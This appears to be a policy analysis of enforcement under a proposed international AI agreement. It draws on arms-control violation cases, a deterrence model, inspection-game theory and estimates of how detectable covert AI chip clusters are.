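A party facing a penalty may prefer to leave the agreement, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions were far above its limit when it gave notice in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so it never faced the deduction of 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne over the limit.

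Arms-control treaties usually require a party to give a reason for withdrawing. Under the standard clause, a party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party itself makes that decision, so the clause's only limit on withdrawal is that the government must explain itself publicly. The notice period is three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left in 2003, and 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was six months in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, and is a year in the Outer Space Treaty.

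Iran may become the next case. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a lawmaker said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). If Iran gave notice, the other members would have three months to respond, without knowing where its enriched uranium is.

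In an AI agreement, three months' notice would leave time for almost four consecutive 23-day runs. The agreement still binds a party that has given notice until the period ends, so these runs would be breaches. But the party has less reason to care about its standing in an agreement it is about to leave.

The MIRI draft uses the supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice, but also requires the departing state to help the coalition certify during that year that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes moving all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, the state could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and that barriers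 to withdrawal are difficult to make work in practice.

Whether a departing state would comply depends on why it is leaving. A small country tired of inspections but dependent on the coalition for trade might well hand over its few clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would not, because it would need the chips. The United States or China would be very unlikely to comply, whatever its reason for leaving. Each would have to give up hardware worth many billions of dollars and all the lawful services that run on it, and under the draft, each would keep its vote on the Council while it prepared to leave.

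The condition may also encourage cheating. The Council might make a violator that stays in the agreement surrender some of its chips, but a state that leaves honestly has to surrender all of them. A government that wanted a larger model would do better to stay in the agreement and hide the training run, or to leave without notice.

The draft's withdrawal article is even less suitable for an injured party. If China trained a forbidden model and the United States wanted to leave in response, the United States would have to wait a year and dismantle its own clusters, while China kept the model. The law on material breach might let the United States suspend the agreement sooner, but the draft should make this explicit. It could allow a party to leave within days, and keep its chips, once inspectors or a technical panel had confirmed a significant breach by another party.

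Scher and colleagues mention some stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. They could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew. Neither method needs the departing state's cooperation, but both share the main drawback of licences that a rival can withhold.

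A more modest rule would require a departing state to return only what it had gained through the agreement, such as chips imported after the other side relaxed its export controls. Penalties for earlier breaches should also continue to apply after withdrawal. General treaty law supports this, and the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 of 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it committed before leaving.

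The return of hardware would also need a timetable. The draft lets the departing state take the whole year, so the other parties might not know until the twelfth month that it meant to keep its chips. If it had to hand over a twelfth of its chips each month, the others would find out after about 30 days. The first missed delivery could then count as a significant breach and start the snapback while the state was still a party.

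## How past arms-control violations were answered

No government has yet had to respond to a breach of an AI agreement, so the evidence on responses comes from arms control. The table gives dates for six disputes. The Syrian dates refer to the attacks that led to a penalty, although Syria had broken the rules before.

| Case | Breach began | Detected | Formal finding | Main response | How it ended |
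|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty, 1972) | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | January 1984 ("almost certainly"); February 1985 (definite) | Diplomatic pressure; the US drops other arms limits, May 1986 | Soviet Union agrees to dismantle it, September 1989 |
| 9M729 missile (INF Treaty, 1987) | Mid-2000s | First suspicions in 2008 | July 2014 | Sanctions and missile research, December 2017 | US withdrawal takes effect, August 2019 |
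| Iraq (Resolution 687, 1991) | April 1991 | June 1991 | August 1991 | Sanctions throughout; air strikes, December 1998 | Invasion, March 2003 |
| North Korea (nuclear safeguards agreement, 1992) | May 1992 | 1992 | April 1993 | Agreed Framework, October 1994 | Leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, January 2003; first nuclear test, October 2006 |
| Syria (Chemical Weapons Convention, member since 2013) | March 2017 | November 2017 | April 2020 | Loss of voting rights, April 2021 | Government falls, December 2024 |
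| Russia's refusal of inspections (New START, 2010) | August 2022 | At once | January 2023 | US withholds its own data, from March 2023 | Treaty expires, February 2026 |

The quickest finding took about four months, far longer than the 23-day training run in the earlier examples. Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the accused government correcting its breach peacefully.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

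The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Large early-warning radars can help guide interceptors, and negotiators saw them as the slowest part of any nationwide defence to build because they take five to seven years. The treaty let each side build new ones only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia. Its receiver building was to be about 80 metres tall, but American intelligence took a year or more to notice it.

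The treaty didn't restrict radars that track satellites. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars and then for advance notice of them, and the Soviet side had refused both. For several years, Moscow therefore defended the radar by saying it was for tracking objects in space. Its design was poorly suited to that purpose. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Soviet representatives eventually had to concede this in the treaty's commission.

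Former Soviet officials later said the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk because the lawful site, near Norilsk, was on permafrost, where construction would have been difficult and expensive. They knew the Krasnoyarsk site was illegal but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality.

The United States imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In May 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In 1988 the Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, but the State Department objected and the administration never declared one. The administration's one diplomatic threat was also weak. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

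However, the United States never accepted a compromise on the radar itself. The Soviet Union offered to stop work if the Americans did the same at their radars in Greenland and Britain, which it said were illegal. It then offered to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month, his foreign minister told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation.

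Koch and colleagues credit American firmness first and Gorbachev second. Podvig and Woolf give more weight to what both governments hoped to gain. Gorbachev wanted START, the next treaty on long-range weapons, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve it while the radar dispute continued. Neither explanation seems sufficient by itself. American pressure failed before Gorbachev took office in 1985, and he then resisted it for more than four years.

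The evidence was good because the radar was visible by satellite. The main problem was the definition of a violation, since the radar's legality depended partly on its purpose. If an AI agreement exempted clusters used for weather forecasting, a party could similarly defend a prohibited cluster by claiming it was for forecasting.

Podvig and Woolf contrast this with a breach that the United States chose not to pursue. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. This let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have, so the breach was arguably more significant than the radar. The two governments settled the matter by agreeing that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

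### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It allowed the parties to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles of that range from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia used this exception to hide a banned missile. It tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of prohibited range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

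The United States was slow to accuse Russia of a violation. The chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* begins with suspicious activity in 2008. American officials began telling members of Congress about their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and published a finding in July 2014. They did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain the paired tests until November 2018.

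Meanwhile, outside experts were discussing the wrong weapon. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) reprints a February 2014 essay in which Schneider concluded that the offending missile was almost certainly the R-500. The State Department later said it was a different missile.

Russia denied the charge throughout and complained that it had seen no evidence. After the United States named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said that it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Russia's most serious counter-accusation was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

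In January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not be converted. American officials replied that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range and that Russia had to destroy the missile.

Podvig and Woolf think that the United States probably had convincing evidence, but it shared this evidence with only some allies. Washington and Moscow therefore never agreed on the basic facts, although they had done so over Krasnoyarsk. The treaty's commission, where experts could have compared technical details, did not meet on the matter until November 2016. The United States also seems to have required Russia to admit the violation before it would discuss a remedy. The evidence was the first obstacle, but better evidence might not have been enough, because Russian officials had complained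 about the treaty for years.

### Leaving the INF Treaty or responding within it

In July 2014 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing whose title included Iklé's question, "After Detection—What?" The three witnesses in the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015) disagreed about how to respond, but none wanted to leave the treaty immediately.

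Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, said that Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty because it barred Russia from having missiles that China, Iran and North Korea had. He thought an American withdrawal would give Russia what it wanted, so he preferred that Moscow take the blame for ending the treaty. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, objected that the United States had no plans for such a missile, that a new one would take money from other programmes, and that American allies were unlikely to accept it on their territory. He suggested briefing the countries within range of the Russian missile, so that others, such as Germany and China, would press Russia too.

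Jim Thomas, a defence analyst, came closest to arguing for withdrawal. He argued that the treaty restricted two countries while China built up a large missile force. He said the United States should try to bring other countries into the treaty, or amend it to allow conventional missiles outside Europe, and should consider withdrawing if both attempts failed. He also said it should start preparing missiles in the meantime, because a believable threat to leave might improve its bargaining position.

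James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, wanted a military response that would preserve the treaty and deny Russia any benefit from the breach. *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton, 2014) proposes giving Russia about six months to correct the violation. If it did not, the United States would test airships in Eastern Europe, carrying radars that can track cruise missiles. If Russia deployed the banned missile, the United States could base the airships there permanently and add interceptors. The United States never tried this. One of the airships broke loose in Maryland in 2015, and Congress cut the programme's funding.

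Thomas Moore, a former Senate adviser on arms control, thought the Obama administration's response was too weak. In *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, published in War on the Rocks, he rejected Krasnoyarsk as a precedent because the Soviet Union had wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, while Russia might not want the INF Treaty at all. He also pointed out that Reagan had deployed missiles in Europe while negotiating. But Moore thought that cancelling the treaty at that point would help only Russia.

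The military response began in December 2017, when the Trump administration announced treaty-compliant research on a ground-launched missile. It also announced economic measures against the companies behind the 9M729, and promised to end both if Russia complied. By then more than three years had passed since the public accusation, and Russia had evidently started deploying the 9M729 a year earlier.

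In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation, so the withdrawal was only partly a penalty. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

This sequence doesn't settle the argument. The measured response came too late to affect Russia's decision to deploy, so its failure is weak evidence of what an earlier one might have achieved. Withdrawal let the United States develop its own missiles, and it tested one about two weeks after the treaty ended. But withdrawal also freed Russia from the rule it had broken, which rewarded Russia if Rademaker was right about what it wanted.

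### Iraq and the further material breach

After a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq also had to give up any work on nuclear weapons. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq falsely denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. In June, inspectors photographed lorries removing uranium-enrichment equipment from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Council found Iraq in material breach in August.

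The main penalty was economic sanctions already in force, which the UN Security Council would lift once Iraq had complied. Council members later disagreed about these terms. The United States and Britain insisted on full compliance, while France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance. Iraq reportedly used bribes and trade to encourage this division. Fifty-nine countries held temporary seats on the Council during the dispute, which made a common policy harder to maintain.

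American and British air strikes in December 1998 were meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, but no inspectors returned for almost four years. The threat of a much larger attack got them back into Iraq in late 2002, although Iraq's cooperation was still incomplete.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002. The resolution again found Iraq in material breach and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. It defined false statements or omissions in a new declaration, and failure to cooperate fully, as a further material breach. Any such breach would go to the Council "for assessment".

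The definition did not make clear whether a faulty declaration was enough or Iraq also had to fail to cooperate, or what "assessment" meant. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use "all necessary means" against it, so the Council had to meet but did not have to vote. France, Russia and China said that only the Council could authorise force. Just after the Council adopted the resolution, the American ambassador had told it that the text contained no "automaticity". Britain sought a second resolution, gave up in March 2003, and joined the invasion days later.

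Iraq maintained that it had no prohibited weapons left, and it was largely right. Investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had probably destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war. It did so in secret, which was itself a violation and left inspectors unable to confirm that the weapons were gone. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted to deter Iran.

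Iraq's procedural breaches were real and easy to prove, but governments wrongly took its concealment as evidence that the weapons still existed. Presuming that a hidden cluster was intended for a forbidden run, as suggested earlier, risks the same error. An innocent party can rebut such a presumption only if it has kept the necessary records. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction. This rule would help because it gives owners a reason to destroy the chips in front of witnesses. Parties could apply the same rule to the deletion of a model, although inspectors still could not rule out hidden copies.

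### North Korea

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. In May 1992 it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The agency's analysis of samples from the site suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, saying they were ordinary military facilities and accusing the agency of serving the United States. In March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

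The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* cites this decision and the Board's 1991 finding against Iraq as examples of an international body judging a breach. The definition of a violation, the evidence and the finding all worked reasonably well, and the process took less than a year.

The problem was governments' willingness to respond to North Korea's breach. China opposed sanctions, and in May 1993 the Security Council merely called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States considered sanctions and an attack on the reactor before negotiating the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.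 Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions much of the credit for North Korea's decision. But the deal delayed a full accounting of the missing plutonium for years, so North Korea received benefits before its original breach was resolved.

The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea denied this and said the United States had broken its own promises and was threatening it. It expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal. Other governments disputed this but could not make North Korea stay. An AI agreement should state that a party that suspends its withdrawal must restart the notice period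 if it later decides to leave.

North Korea promised again to disarm during six-country talks in 2005, then tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The heaviest United Nations sanctions came after that test and later ones. In 2010 North Korea showed an enrichment plant to American visitors. Koch and colleagues conclude that the regime saw the weapons as essential to its survival, and that only a credible threat of major military action or the loss of China's support might have changed its mind.

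### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Chemical attacks continued. The breach was easy to define because the convention forbids any use of chemical weapons.

Making a finding was difficult because the convention's inspectors could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. A joint investigation with the United Nations assigned responsibility for several attacks until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. The convention's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible.

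In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah on three days in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office, a penalty they had never imposed before.

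Syria denied using chemical weapons and said its opponents had staged the attacks. Russia argued that the investigating team was illegitimate because only the Security Council could assign responsibility for such attacks.

The procedure worked as Article XII intends, with a deadline followed by a loss of rights, and no single country could block it. But the penalty came four years after the attacks and deprived Syria of very little, since it had been losing the important votes anyway. Heavier measures would have needed the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. The new authorities invited inspectors in after the Assad government fell in December 2024, so the invitation is little evidence that the penalty worked.

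### New START

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. American officials replied that Russian inspectors faced no such barrier. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and for failing to meet in the treaty's commission.

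The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine and of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own detailed data in March 2023 and most of its notifications in June, describing these steps as countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia complied.

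The response applied the law on countermeasures carefully. It was proportionate and reversible, and it left the warhead limits in place. But it failed, probably because Russia had already decided it could do without the data exchange. The problem was the response, since the rule was clear, nobody disputed that inspectors had been kept out, and the finding took less than six months.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Schneider, a strong critic of Russia's record, the State Department disclosed that year that Russia had probably exceeded the main limits more than once. He adds that the United States seems to have kept observing them. He suspects that Russia used the absence of inspections to deploy many more warheads, but that absence also makes it hard for anyone outside Russia to show whether he is right.

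### Comparing the responses

Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about four cases: Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea and Germany's evasion of the disarmament terms in the Treaty of Versailles. They conclude that the most important factor may be a difference in stakes. In three of the cases, the violator generally cared more about continuing the violation than the other parties cared about stopping it. Britain and France, for example, were tired of enforcing the Versailles terms by 1927, while Germany still wanted to recover its position as a great power.

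The study's other conclusions are less well supported. Koch and colleagues think authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, but they acknowledge that Germany was a democracy for most of the period they examine. They also find that governments are more likely to break an agreement they were forced to accept, which fits Germany and Iraq. Their claim that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce rests on Krasnoyarsk alone. The INF Treaty and New START were also bilateral, and the disputes over them did not end in compliance. With 12 questions and only four cases, it is impossible to tell which factors determined the outcomes.

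The general state of relations between the parties may matter more than any of these. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then a State Department official, reviewed 35 years of American assessments. He argued that Moscow's non-compliance closely followed the wider security environment, from Cold War tension through a period of relaxation to renewed competition. Podvig and Woolf similarly conclude that resolving a dispute depends mainly on whether both parties still see arms control as a way to protect their security. If so, penalties in an AI agreement might work best when relations are good, which is also when the parties need them least.

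Formal punishments have rarely been tested in arms control. Almost half of international agreements on economics and human rights include them, but a much smaller share of security agreements do. Treaties that provide for punishment usually leave it to an existing international organisation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no punishments, while the International Coffee Agreements that began in the early 1960s set them out in great detail. Governments may have left them out of security treaties deliberately, perhaps because they preferred to respond informally. In the six cases here, the clearest use of a penalty set out in the treaty itself was Syria's loss of voting rights, which was also one of the mildest responses.

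These six disputes, like the study by Koch and colleagues, cannot show how often consequences deter violations. There are also too few of them to calculate a success rate, especially since some governments appear in several.

The record is hard to apply to AI. Nuclear and chemical programmes need special materials, and missiles need flight tests that other countries can observe, while a forbidden training run may use the same chips as lawful work. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished when Gorbachev gave it up, so the United States had time for six years of diplomacy. A 23-day training run would be over after six weeks of diplomacy, and the violator could have copied the model by then.

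## How definitions and consequences change the deterrent value of monitoring

With so little history to go on, a simple model can at least show how the parts of an agreement affect one another. It covers one government deciding whether to carry out a forbidden training run, and it uses five quantities:

- *B* is what the government gains if nobody detects the run.
- *b* is what it keeps if the monitors do detect the run, for example because somebody has already copied the model.
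- *p* is the chance that the monitors detect the run.
- *r* is the chance that the other parties respond after a detection.
- *C* is what the response costs the violator.

Complying is worth 0. A government that cheats gains *B* with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* it keeps *b* and can expect to lose *rC*. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p)B + p(b − rC),

and the agreement deters it if this is less than 0, which is the same as

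p(B − b + rC) > B.

If *B* = 100, *b* = 40, *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, *C* has to exceed about 213, more than twice what the violator would gain from an undetected run. These four values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Change from the starting values | Penalty needed (*C*) |
|---|---|
| None | 213 |
| Response more likely (*r* = 0.9) | 119 |
| Detection before the violator gains anything (*b* = 0) | 133 |
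| Both of these | 74 |
| Better monitoring (*p* = 0.9) | 102 |
| Later detection (*b* = 80) | 293 |

Making a response more likely deters violations nearly as much here as raising the chance of detection from 60% to 90%, and it may not require new inspectors.

If *rC* is smaller than *b*, even certain detection doesn't deter a violation, because the violator still expects to gain more than it loses. This is Iklé's argument about detection in algebraic form. With the starting values, a penalty below 80 doesn't deter, however good the monitoring is.

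The model also shows that a heavier penalty can deter less if it would hurt the enforcers too, because they may be less willing to impose it. For example, a penalty of 400 that they would impose a quarter of the time deters less than a penalty of 213 that they would impose half the time.

Deterrence depends on what the potential violator believes *p* and *r* to be. The Soviet officials who expected Washington to treat the Krasnoyarsk radar as a technicality were assuming that *r* was low.

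### What definitions do

A clear definition mainly raises *r*. If inspectors must be admitted to a site within 24 hours, everyone can see whether they were, so a government that would rather not respond has little room to dispute whether a violation occurred. A ban on research that "dramatically" reduces the computation needed for training leaves much more room for dispute.

Broad definitions catch more violators but also produce more false alarms. Let *f* be the chance that a compliant party sets off an alarm, and suppose that the others respond to false alarms as often as to real ones. Complying is now worth −*frC* instead of 0, and the condition becomes

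C > (B − p(B − b)) / (r(p − f)).

With *f* = 0.1 and the other starting values, the penalty has to exceed 256 instead of 213. Its deterrent effect depends on the difference between *p* and *f*, so if innocent parties set off alarms as often as guilty ones, no penalty would deter anyone.

A broad definition can still be worthwhile. Suppose that treating every undeclared cluster as a breach raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 and *f* from 0 to 0.1. The penalty needed for deterrence falls to 193 because the extra detections outweigh the false alarms. However, each compliant party can expect to lose about 10 to mistaken penalties, which is a reason not to sign.

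The standard of proof involves a similar choice. In the earlier example, a second independent check cut the detection rate from 90% to 81% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. With *b* = 40 and *r* = 0.5, this raises the penalty needed from 108 to 127. But governments are presumably more willing to act on a confirmed alarm, and if confirmation raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.59, that offsets the lower detection rate.

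Some definitions take effect too late. If a breach exists only once a run passes 10^24 FLOP, a violator planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP has done a fifth of the work before anyone can accuse it. A rule based on tested capability takes effect even later, because the model has to exist first, and *b* may then be almost as large as *B*. If the agreement requires runs to be reported in advance, an unreported run is a breach from its first day, when the violator has gained almost nothing.

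A clear threshold such as 10^24 FLOP lets developers know exactly how much compute they may use, and some will train to 99% of it. The option of a lawful run just below the threshold makes violations easier to deter. If such a run is worth 30 to a government, crossing the threshold adds less, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from 213 to 113. But the parties must accept whatever the lawful runs produce, so they should set the threshold below the level they fear.

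Runs near the limit also cause false alarms. If inspectors' estimates of FLOP have a standard deviation of 10%, a lawful run at 95% of the limit will appear to exceed it about 30% of the time. Inspectors could raise an alarm only when an estimate reaches 120% of the limit. That would cut the rate to below 1%, but developers would soon learn to treat 120% as the real limit.

### Why inspections and violations are partly random

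So far *p* has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how often inspectors visit, and inspectors and violators each try to anticipate the other. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the mathematical study of this contest to the arms-control problems of the 1960s. One of the earliest examples is a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends to repeated violations.

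In its simplest form, Dresher's game lasts two months, and the inspector can make one visit. A state that wants to cheat once gains 1 if it does so in a month without a visit and loses 1 if the inspector is there. Before the second month, it can see whether the inspector has used the visit. If the inspector's timing were predictable, the state would cheat in the other month. The inspector does best by visiting in the first month with a probability of one third and otherwise saving the visit for the second. The state then expects to gain a third of a unit whether it cheats at once or waits and cheats only if the visit has been used. The state has to randomise too, because an inspector who could predict its choice would time the visit accordingly.

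Suppose that, in a single period, a state that commits a violation gains 100 if it is not inspected and, because of the penalty, loses 100 if it is. The inspectorate loses 5 by inspecting, and loses 100 more from a violation it misses than from one it catches. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, inspectors visit half the time and the state cheats 5% of the time.

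If the state's loss rises from 100 to 300, inspectors need to visit only a quarter of the time to make cheating unattractive, but the state still cheats 5% of the time. Its rate of cheating depends on the inspectorate's costs, because inspectors stop visiting once violations are rarer than that.

The effect of a penalty depends on who benefits from it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In the model, doubling the fine halves both the share of passengers checked and the share who travel without paying. In an AI agreement, handing a violator's chips to the injured party would similarly give that party more reason to inspect, but also a reason to make false accusations.

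Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, revised George Tsebelis's application of the inspection game to crime, basing the payoffs on empirical studies, and found that more severe punishment may reduce offending after all. The equilibrium also assumes that inspectors can freely change how often they visit, which a treaty can prevent by fixing the frequency of inspections.

### Announcing the inspection policy

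In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a random inspection policy and sticking to it. In the single-period example with a loss of 300, suppose the inspectorate commits to visiting slightly more than a quarter of the time. The state now does better by complying, so violations fall from 5% to zero. The inspectorate's average cost also falls, from 5 to about 1.25. With this commitment, a heavier penalty reduces the inspections needed, and violations no longer persist.

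A promise to inspect is hard to keep because, once the state complies, each visit looks like a waste of money, and a government short of funds will want to skip some. If the state expects this, it may start cheating again. The parties could therefore write the frequency into the agreement, pay for the inspections in advance and choose the sites at random by a method that both sides can check. Von Stengel mentions a treaty with an agreed overall frequency and a public randomising device as a possible extension of his model.

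Annual quotas also have a weakness in his model. If the inspection policy is announced, the state complies while the inspector has visits left and cheats once they run out. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year, so a state that received its twentieth in October would know that its undeclared sites were safe from another until the quota was renewed. Setting an average frequency instead, with some chance of another visit at any time, avoids this.

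Inspectors should announce the odds of a visit without revealing the date. If they visit a site on the first of every month, a violator with enough chips to finish a run in 23 days can start on the second and be done before they return. If they instead visit each day with a probability of one in 30, they make the same number of visits on average but have a 54% chance of visiting at least once during the run. Munich's experience suggests that real inspections are often less random than the theory requires. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas in the model the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors.

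False alarms make it more important for an inspector to commit in advance to how it will verify. Avenhaus considers an arms-control inspector who can choose whether to verify at all, and assumes that a false alarm harms both sides. If the state were certain to comply, verification could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop verifying, and the state could then cheat. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium. Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the inspector always verifies and announces how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The inspector does best by choosing the lowest false-alarm rate that still makes cheating unprofitable, and the state complies. An AI agreement could do the same by specifying in advance how large a discrepancy in a site's electricity or chip records will trigger an inquiry.

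### The chance of finding a secret project

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and a renewed race at 1.0. Compared with cooperating, a violator therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country detects the violation in time and restarts its own programme. If the other country always restarts its programme after timely detection, a 32% chance of such detection is enough to deter a violation.

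This is surprisingly low, and it would reassure few governments, because a violator that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. With the most monitoring they would pay for, the chance of timely detection at the start of the pause is about 49%.

Estimates of the real chance are scarce. The most optimistic figure concerns Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, assuming that most are in data centres too large to hide and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of the relevant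 computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

These figures are the share of chips found, not the chance of finding a secret project. A secret project would use the chips that the search missed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. If each matched an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

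Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, and further work could probably trace many of the others. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for, roughly three times the Plan A estimate, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They cannot rule out that an adversary that conceals its sites could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They do not convert this into a probability, partly because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what those agencies can detect.

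A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a higher figure, a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's computing power. A reply points out that this estimate doesn't account for detection, so it describes what a government might divert rather than what it could keep hidden.

Electricity use may not reveal a covert cluster, because a determined state might be able to power one without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about spies, leaks and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, including some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

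Dividing a secret project among many sites might not protect it from discovery. Suppose a state spreads 300,000 chips over 30 hidden sites, and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each site in a given year. If the discoveries are independent, inspectors have a 79% chance of finding at least one site that year. This helps them stop the project only if it takes months to prepare, since the training itself may take days. Finding one site would be enough to establish a breach, but it might not lead inspectors to the other 29.

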